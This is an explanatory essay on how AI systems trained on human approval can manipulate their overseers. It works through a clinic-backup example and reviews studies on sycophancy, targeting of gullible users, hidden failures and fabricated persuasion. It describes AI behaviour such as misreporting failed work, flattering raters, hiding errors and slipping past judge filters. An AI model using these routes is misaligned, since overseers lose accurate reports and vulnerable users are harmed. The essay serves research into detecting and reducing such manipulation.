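# How an approval-seeking AI could manipulate its overseer

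## What an approval-seeking AI is and where a rating can be moved

An approval-seeking AI is a system that picks the action it expects a person to rate highest, or a system whose training rewarded high ratings. The person who rates is the overseer, and the rating an action gets is its approval. Many current chatbots and assistants fit the second description because their developers trained them partly on human judgements of their answers. Approval is an appealing target because people can often recognise good work even when they could not write down a rule for it. But an AI can raise its rating either by doing better work or by changing what the overseer sees, believes, feels or values without improving the work. The latter is manipulation of the overseer, though philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation.

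### The considered rating and the quick one

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), briefly defined the idea in his 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. In the essay, an agent called Arthur acts for an overseer called Hugh. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur is rarely sure what Hugh would answer, so it averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. Christiano also puts the question more simply, asking what number from 0 to 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good it is.

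An agent that pursues an outcome, such as winning a game of chess, searches for whatever moves bring it about, including moves that no onlooker would understand. Arthur instead plays the move that Hugh would think good, which may be a worse move. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Christiano thought this limit could be high, because Hugh's rating is hypothetical. A hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than any employer would pay for, and he can call on assistants and powerful computers. Christiano also expected an approval-seeking agent to have less reason to deceive its overseer than one that pursues an outcome.

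A real system cannot consult the hypothetical Hugh, so it needs a stand-in. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is a training scheme that Christiano proposed), points out that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Human inspectors could not keep up with an AI that did the same, so a learned substitute has to judge in their place, and its judgments can differ from theirs.

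The common substitute comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs so that the scores predict the raters' choices. In the last stage, training adjusts the language model towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The link between scores and choices is usually

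P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The scores absorb whatever regularly moved the raters, good reasons and bad ones alike, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

The people whose ratings go into this process get much less time than Hugh's few hours. A woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models told the *Guardian* in 2025 that her time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces the report. Google replied that such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as quoted in Futurism's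 *AI Grunt Work*. Her account is therefore evidence about the pace of rating work, but it does not establish a fault in Gemini's training.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firm quick ratings are. Fifty people recruited online did a standard comparison task in which they read two AI responses, picked the better one, and on some trials explained the choice. On four of each person's twenty trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response under a heading that called it their choice. In 91% of those 200 cases, the person did not notice the swap, or at least did not object. The sample is small, and the experiment tests how well people hold on to a choice more than how well they choose. Still, a rater who can explain why the rejected response was better probably did not have very solid grounds for the original choice.

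In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing rating data. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They still think most raters probably have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that the problem is mostly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

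A developer could fix some of this with money. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) classify mistakes from lack of time, attention or care as tractable. They classify two other problems as fundamental: people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and people can be misled.

### The approval gap

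A simple sum keeps the quality of an action apart from everything else that goes into its rating:

rating = informed rating + approval gap

The informed rating is the one the overseer would give if she were well informed and attentive and judged by values that the agent had not altered. It is close to Christiano's considered rating, but adds the condition about values because long reflection would not undo a change in what the overseer cares about. Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection partly because he worried that very long thought might itself shift a person's priorities. The approval gap is the actual rating minus the informed rating.

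In this example, an AI agent selects and runs the data backup for a small clinic. The backup holds copies of the patient records, appointments and bills that the clinic would need to carry on after a fire or a break-in. The clinic's manager, who is not a computer specialist, rates each of the agent's actions from 0 to 10, usually between other tasks. All the numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose the agent has two ways to back up a clinic's data. It could copy the data every night to a site across town and test once a month that the copy can be restored, or it could copy the data to a drive in the clinic's own server cupboard and never test the copy.

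| Plan | Informed rating | Approval gap | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site copy with monthly test | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Drive in the cupboard, no test | 3 | +5 | 8 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest actual rating will install the drive in the cupboard, and the manager will be pleased with it until the fire starts.

The gap for the off-site plan is negative. The manager marks that plan down by a point because the monthly test slows her computers and she doesn't know what it is for. If the agent explains the test and her rating rises to 8, an ordinary, useful explanation has closed the gap. So a rise in the rating after the agent has spoken doesn't by itself show whether the agent informed or manipulated her. That depends on whether her rating moved towards the informed rating or away from it.

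Some gaps between the actual and informed ratings come from the manager, who when tired makes mistakes about even a candid report, and some of those mistakes will favour the agent by luck. A manipulation route is a way for the agent to raise approval by widening the gap instead of acting better. Only the actual rating is on record, so estimating the informed rating requires a measure of the backup's quality that the agent could not influence, such as an outside technician's attempt to restore the files.

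### One rating from start to finish

The drive in the cupboard received 8 points when it deserved 3. The extra five points can come from several stages between the action and the rating, which are easiest to follow in order.

The agent's first route to a better rating is choosing which options to present. It offers the manager two plans, the drive and a complete duplicate of the clinic's computer system at forty times the price, and doesn't mention the off-site copy. She can compare only the plans she knows about, so the drive looks like common sense.

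Then the agent shows her information about the drive, and it can mislead her in two ways. It can make poor work look good by shaping the work around the signs she checks. For example, she looks for a green tick on the backup screen each morning, and the agent has set the tick to appear once the job has run, whether or not the files are readable. It can also disclose information selectively. Its report correctly gives the drive's price, speed and brand, but leaves out that the drive sits half a metre from the computer it is meant to protect.

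The AI can also influence a rating through framing, by presenting the same facts differently. For example, "keeps your data on the premises" and "would burn along with the originals" describe the same drive. Length and tone can affect the rating too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data, the tendencies to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

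Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a preference label reflects the rater's condition, such as mood and attention, as well as the quality of the output. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it but has not yet measured an effect, and it concerns stress from working conditions rather than from the AI. But an AI that talks to its overseer can also affect her mood and attention. It can influence the manager's mood through flattery, agreement or emotional appeals, for example by opening its message with praise for her foresight in last year's budget. It can also take advantage of her trust and fatigue without saying anything false or flattering. If the message arrives at seven in the evening as the fortieth request of the week, after thirty-nine that were fine, she may approve it without reading to the end.

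She then weighs what she has taken in by her values, in this case how much a lower bill matters to her compared with the risk of losing patient records. A framed message can make her give cost more weight in a single decision, but changing her values has a larger and longer-lasting effect. If the agent's reports have praised every saving for a year and never mentioned recovery, she may have come to believe that a good backup is a cheap one. She would then give the drive an 8 even when fully informed and wide awake. The definition of the informed rating therefore refers to values the agent has not altered. Without that clause, the gap between her actual rating and her informed rating would disappear when the manipulation had worked most thoroughly.

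Finally, the clinic's software records a number. Suppose the manager had typed 3 and the agent had changed the stored figure to 8. The agent would have gained just as much, but the manager's opinion of the drive would not have changed. The agent would have tampered with the record, not manipulated the manager. In the sum above, the rating and the gap would both stay the same, and a false entry would replace the rating after the manager had entered it.

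Byrnes takes a similar distinction from a 2018 post by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximise the output of a scoring function will edit the function, which Demski called the easy problem of wireheading (acting on a reward signal directly instead of on what the signal should measure). An agent built to maximise a human's evaluation will deceive or manipulate the human, which he called the hard problem. In the clinic, the technician can revoke the agent's permission to write to the ratings file, and a log of changes would expose an edit. But she cannot remove the agent's ability to influence the manager's judgement, because the manager can't rate the agent unless it tells her something.

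### Planned and selected manipulation

An agent can come to use any of these routes with or without a plan. Suppose the clinic's agent sends its risky requests in the evening. It may have reasoned that the manager reads less carefully after six and held them until then, which is planned manipulation. Or it may have sent requests at all hours during training, and because the late ones got higher ratings, training strengthened the habit of sending late. This is selected manipulation, which requires no thought about the manager, though she receives the same message at the same hour in both cases.

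*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines the two concepts behind this distinction, incentive and intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Selected manipulation needs only the incentive, though a system with too little data or training may never discover the behaviour. Intent is harder to establish, and Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on what would count as showing it.

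*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case that fits the selected kind. A system was learning to handle objects with a mechanical claw while a human judged its performance. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which earned approval for a skill it did not have. The system could have learned this without any notion of a judge or a point of view, because some positions of the claw earned better ratings than others. The same could hold for every route in the table below, so an agent with no plan to deceive anyone may still use all of them.

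| Route | What it changes | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the options | Which actions the overseer compares | The agent lists its preferred supplier beside two that are plainly worse. |
| Making poor work look good | What the overseer's checks pick up | The agent copies thousands of trivial files first, so that the daily count of saved files looks high. |
| Selective disclosure | Which facts reach the overseer | The agent reports 29 successful nights and omits the one on which patient records failed to copy. |
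| Framing | How the same facts come across | The agent writes "saves 98 files in every 100" instead of "loses 2 in every 100". |
| Flattery, agreement and emotional appeals | The overseer's mood and her attitude to the agent | The agent endorses the manager's mistaken guess that the supplier caused yesterday's fault. |
| Relying on trust and fatigue | How closely the overseer looks | The agent places a risky change in the middle of a long run of routine requests. |
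| Changing the overseer's values | The standards by which the overseer judges | Months of reports treat speed as the mark of a good backup, until the manager does too. |

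## How training on ratings selects manipulation that nobody planned

The last stage of RLHF adjusts the model towards high scores in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes many outputs, which vary partly by chance, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

Suppose the clinic's agent writes a hundred reports during training about nights when the backup failed. Ninety open with the failure, and the manager gives them an average rating of 4. The other ten happen to open with the week's successful nights and mention the failure in the last line, which she rarely reaches. Those average 7. After one round of training, perhaps thirty reports in a hundred bury the failure. A few of those leave it out altogether and score higher still, so the next round reinforces leaving it out. Because the manager's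 ratings reflect her oversights as well as her good judgement, training teaches the agent to hide failures even though it never planned to.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta ran a version of this loop on real users. Users of its chatbot could attach a heart to a reply. They did so for about one reply in a thousand, often as they left a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it said goodbye turn after turn to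 one user who typed gibberish.

Han and colleagues think most of the extra hearts came from a more cheerful tone, which some users may simply have liked. The goodbyes are harmless, but they are a clear example of selection because training made them more common without improving the conversations.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what the same loop selects when the subject is addiction or theft. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Language models simulated the users, because collecting real people's feedback on such replies would have been costly and ethically questionable. Another model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.

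In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. KTO, an algorithm that learns from single examples marked good or bad, then updated the chatbot, and the updated chatbot held the next round of conversations. Training went on until the ratings stopped rising.

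| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for an urge such as drinking, gambling or stealing. | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or ask for more details as if nothing had failed |
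| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user asks about a disputed topic and gives away an opinion. | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicines from her pharmacy and replacing them after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it. KTO relies on chance variation to find such replies, so some early replies must have been slightly more indulgent than the rest and earned slightly better ratings.

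Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. These are all small models by 2026 standards. A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad replies. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues also concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably turn out to be enjoyable. The booking result carries over most easily to real services because no user in that setting, gullible or not, can see the failed tool call. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), which found a milder form of the effect with human raters.

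### Why 2% of users can be enough

Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population. Notes on each user, like those a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations, suggested either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. Only the gullible users rewarded the model for indulging them. When they made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

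To see why, suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 with everyone, while an indulgent reply scores 0.9 with the 2% of people who are exploitable and 0.3 with the other 98%.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Indulgent with everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 | 0.312 |
| Indulgent only with the 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.606 |

With these scores, indulging everyone scores higher than honesty only if more than half the users are exploitable. If the model can identify the exploitable users, indulging only them scores higher than honesty, however few they are.

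That condition is demanding. Let p be the exploitable share of users, h the share of those users whom the model indulges, and f the share of all other users whom it indulges by mistake. Then

average score = 0.6 + 0.3 × [p × h − (1 − p) × f].

If 2% of users are exploitable, the model needs good cues to tell them from the rest. Even if it recognises every exploitable user, it gains overall only if it wrongly indulges fewer than about one in 49 of the others.

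Williams and colleagues tested several cues in populations where half the users were exploitable. In one test, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the exploitable users faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because that word prompts a safety-trained model to take more care. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the rest. In the formula, these rates raise the average to 0.683 when half the users are exploitable, but lower it to 0.546 when only 2% are. A model with cues that weak would do better to stay honest in the second population, and Williams and colleagues likewise expected the rates to shift with the mix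 of users.

Targeting raises the average in the table by only 0.006, which a developer watching that average would read as a slight improvement. The effect on training can be much larger, because every indulgent reply to an exploitable user scores 0.9 and outranks every honest reply. If the developer keeps the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations as good examples, up to a third of those examples could come from the exploitable 2%.

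Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its output. The clinic's agent, by contrast, has one overseer and a long record of her reactions. An agent can target occasions as well as people, so this one could gain by being candid with her almost always and misleading her in the 2% of cases where she is easiest to mislead.

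### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of human judgements about harmful replies. In the therapy setting this did little, even when such data made up three quarters of the training material. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice), but those tests were already poor at catching the problem, since they don't include the notes about gullible users that set off the behaviour. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference.

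The other remedy was to have a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

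In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions classified hiding an error from the user as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When a judge filters replies, training favors those that both please the user and pass the filter. It therefore selects manipulation that neither the user nor the judge notices, which is more likely to be a subtle nudge than a plain lie.

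### What the model's reasoning gives away

Christiano's *In defense of maximization*, an essay on Arbital, considers a planned form of the problem, in which the action with the highest approval might be one "optimized to be misunderstood by the overseer". One of his remedies is for the overseer to judge the agent's internal steps as well, and to withhold approval from any step that looks for ways to fool her. This might stop an agent that reasons about when the manager is tired, but it would do less about the agent that buries failed backups out of habit. That habit formed through training on hundreds of rated reports, without the agent having to look for ways to mislead anyone, so an inspector might find only a decision to start with the good news in its reasoning.

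Williams and colleagues had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, although its training had not involved any written reasoning. With exploitable users, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as for the user's own good. Quite often it also expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose, which an attentive inspector could catch. Openly harmful motives were rare. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the written reasoning cannot show whether it intended to manipulate anyone. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that training on rewards can produce plausible justifications of this kind, which can lead a small model checking the reasoning to approve a reply it would otherwise have flagged.

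### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, give the clearest later support for the selection effect. They trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, arguing before an AI juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of a conviction. When the juror began at 10%, training raised the smallest model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points and its invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. Misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most closely associated with a large shift, but so were honest tactics such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between the two.

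The prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own inventions. Wei and colleagues asked different versions of a model whether claims the model had made up were true. Later versions accepted more of the false claims, even though any one version found the later inventions easier to spot. So at least some of the fabrication was not lying in the usual sense, and a test of whether the model knew its claims were false would have missed it.

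The results on remedies are somewhat more encouraging than those from 2024. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a little training on clean examples, and a reward penalty for bad tactics. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, stayed closer to the therapy setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations rated by simulated users, some of whom held harmful views about their own problems, and then gave it a general test of deception. The trained model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases when none of the users held such views, 30.5% when 10% did, and 28.8% when 20% did. The rise was substantial only at 50% and above. This is weak evidence for an effect at 10%, and it concerns deception in general, whereas Williams and colleagues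 measured behaviour towards the exploitable users themselves. Neither of these later studies used human users or repeated the 2% condition.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

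OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals or a comparison with the thumbs data removed, so it's unclear how much that data contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence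 that it did so in general.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. This trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

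OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. The volunteers may catch problems that thumbs-up ratings miss, if OpenAI asks them more than whether they like the model.

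## Telling informing from manipulating when the person advised gives the rating

Good information can raise a rating as easily as flattery can. The rating the person would give if they were informed would distinguish the two, but it isn't recorded, so telling honest messages from manipulative ones requires some other sign.

The clinic's agent might send any of the four messages below to win approval for the backup plan it has proposed. The explanation and the fire story are for the off-site copy, and the burglary remark and the nagging are for the drive in the cupboard.

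| Message | What the agent writes | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "The monthly test slows your computers, but it shows whether we could restore the copy." | True and relevant |
| Burglary remark | "Burglars broke into the off-site supplier last year." | True, but they took two laptops from reception and got nowhere near the backups |
| Fire story | "Two clinics in this county burned down last year." | False, but the manager had thought a fire almost impossible, and the story brings her estimate of the risk close to the truth |
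| Nagging | "Can I install the drive now?", every hour until she says yes | Makes no claim about the drive |

All four work. The explanation and the fire story both raise the manager's rating of the off-site copy from 7 to 8, which is the rating it deserves. A lie that happens to correct a mistake therefore does as well as an honest explanation when judged only by the approval gap.

### What philosophers count as manipulation

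Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main accounts of what defines it.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal advertising as people imagine it. It covers none of the clinic messages, since the manager can think about each one before she answers. Taken loosely, to mean any influence other than rational argument, it covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as influence that damages a person's reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo's version includes cases where people do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This fits the fire story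 well, because the manager is right to want a copy off site but wrong about why. Noggle objects that "reason" has many senses, and that defenders of such accounts have to say which one they mean.

Noggle's own account, from 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, as in the fire story, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision, as with the burglary remark. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, rejects this account but still calls it the most influential one. The account's best-known gap is that it leaves out nagging, which involves no trickery.

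Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief is faulty. If a belief is faulty only when the influencer thinks it is, then an AI that believes the false claims it makes up isn't manipulating anyone. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained came close to this case, since later versions accepted more of their own false claims. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's definition also requires the influence to be intentional. This requirement excludes the agent that buries the news of failed backups out of habit.

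A third account defines manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) apply it to online services, which they say manipulate people by covertly targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. The burglary remark fits this account, because the manager can't see why the agent mentioned that fact and no other. Nagging again fits poorly, as do guilt trips and peer pressure, because the target usually knows what is going on. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone doesn't hide that either. The account can also cover too much when applied to AI. Hardly anyone understands how a language model arrives at its words, so in one sense even the honest explanation is a hidden influence.

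Other philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation, which covers nagging. In an early example, a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset if he refused. Some define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. An overseer can still use this definition, since either one can get a bad plan approved.

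Carroll and colleagues offer four dimensions of manipulation instead of a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive and intent concern the AI system. Covertness is how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her. They find problems with each dimension. An incentive is not strictly necessary for manipulation, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Nor is all deliberate influence harmful. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what its students believe. On covertness, they depart from ordinary usage by calling influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't accept it. The nagging would therefore count as coercion.

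### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests. The accuracy test, from the trickery account, is whether the manager's beliefs became more accurate. The choice test, from the dimension of harm, is whether her choice was better, judged by her own informed values. The no-rating test, from incentive and intent, is whether the agent would have sent the message if it could not affect the rating. The disclosure test, from the idea of hidden influence, is whether the influence lasts once she knows what the agent was doing and why.

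| Message | More accurate beliefs? | Better choice? | Sent with no rating at stake? | Survives disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | Depends on the agent | Probably |
| Burglary remark | Yes about the burglary, no about the risk | No | Depends on the agent | No |
| Fire story | No about past fires, yes about the risk | Yes | Depends on the agent | No |
| Nagging | No change | No | Depends on the agent | Often |

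The accuracy test can give conflicting results because one message can change several beliefs at once. Suppose the manager had assumed that no burglar had ever broken into the supplier, and had put the chance of the off-site copy failing at 2%. After the burglary remark, she is right about the burglary but puts the chance of failure at 10%, when the true figure is 1%. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. If the test counts only the beliefs that the decision depends on, it flags the burglary remark but passes the fire story, because her estimate of the fire risk has become more accurate.

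It also takes someone who knows the truth, and for much everyday advice nobody does. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a chatbot with a hidden aim could move people's beliefs. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions, the model had secret instructions to steer them toward either a beneficial aim or a harmful one, such as taking financial risks or giving up personal data. Before and after a conversation of five to ten turns, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

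These ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. That figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose model had no hidden aim, so it overstates the effect of the hidden aims. Better evidence of their effect is that the odds of a person moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model pursued a harmful aim. But many of the statements, such as one that AI can provide emotional support, are matters of opinion, so the experiment can show that hidden aims moved people but not whether a given person ended up better or worse informed. It also stopped at the end of the conversation, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

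The choice test avoids some of this by looking only at what the manager decides. She can apply it without settling what counts as manipulation. But the fire story passes again, and the false belief stays with her after the decision. Next month she may turn down a cheaper insurance policy because she thinks clinic fires are common. An honest message can also fail the test. If she had asked whether the supplier had ever had a break-in, the burglary remark would have been an honest answer, but she might still have overreacted and chosen the drive.

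The test also needs something to compare her choice with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But "without it" could mean that the agent says nothing, that it gives a full account of both plans, or that the manager asks someone else. A vague and slightly misleading report may count as a benefit compared with silence but as harm compared with a full account. The manager also needs to know her own informed values, which is difficult if a year of the agent's reports has shaped them.

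For the no-rating test, a developer could tell the agent that nobody will rate its message and see whether the agent still sends it. Carroll and colleagues describe a related test for intent: change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over the person. Such tests can expose an agent that plans. But an agent that cares only about its ratings would also stop giving honest explanations when nobody is rating them, so those would fail the no-rating test too. The test also misses selected manipulation, because the agent will go on burying failures out of habit when no rating is at stake. To catch that, the developer would have to train a second agent without those ratings and compare the two.

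A more useful variation follows from Moti Gorin's view that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. The developer changes the facts while keeping the manager's opinion fixed, then does the reverse. If the agent recommends the drive whenever she seems to like it, whatever state the drive is in, its advice depends on her opinion and not on how well the drive would serve as a backup. The test requires no assumptions about what the agent intended. It could still miss an agent that picks the right plan and then argues for it with the fire story.

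### What disclosure does to influence

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran an experiment close to the disclosure test. They had 488 people in the United States seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. For about half, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the agent could be manipulative. It also tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it served.

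People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's aim, and people with it moved 3.3. The system had offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, so some of the rise in both groups may be drift back towards the middle, but that would not explain the 12-point difference between them. Smith and colleagues did not test the warning, the tags and the explanations separately, so any one of them could account for most of that difference.

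Disclosure therefore removed most of the influence. But the experiment had no group that talked to an honest agent with similar warnings attached, so it's hard to tell whether DISARM removed manipulation in particular or made people discount advice in general. People who saw the warnings had much less trust in the agent's good intentions, at 3.5 out of 7 against 5.0 for the others, and a drop like that could make people ignore good advice as well. The clinic's manager, for example, might cancel the monthly test if she were told, truthfully, that the agent explained it because explanations raise its ratings.

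Nagging shows the opposite failure, because the manager knows what the agent is doing from the second message onwards and gives in anyway to make it stop. Most people in the DISARM group did not confront the agent either. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% offered no resistance.

DISARM also took its labels from a plan that an overseer would not normally see, in which the agent had to write down its tactic and aim before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Shen and colleagues also found that existing tools for spotting manipulation worked poorly. Of the nine scores they calculated for their conversations, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably linked to how far people's beliefs moved,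 and the link was weak (a correlation of 0.14). Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but good advice can also cause a large change. The burglary remark suggests that the text is a poor guide because the problem can lie in what the agent left out, even when nothing is wrong with the sentence itself.

### Why conformity can earn more than candour

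The clinic's manager takes the agent's advice and also rates it, using the same beliefs that the advice was meant to improve. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied this arrangement in firms and showed that when a supervisor's opinion determines a worker's evaluation, the worker has a reason to agree with the supervisor.

In the basic model that Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises, a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can produce an estimate, which gets more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can reward him only for coming close to her estimate.

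This is a reasonable rule as long as the employee does not know her figure. Both estimates tend towards the truth, so careful work usually brings his closer to hers, and his best guess at what she thinks is whatever he honestly believes. Once he has a hint of her opinion, his best report shifts towards it. In the simplest case,

best report = (1 − w) × his own estimate + w × the hint,

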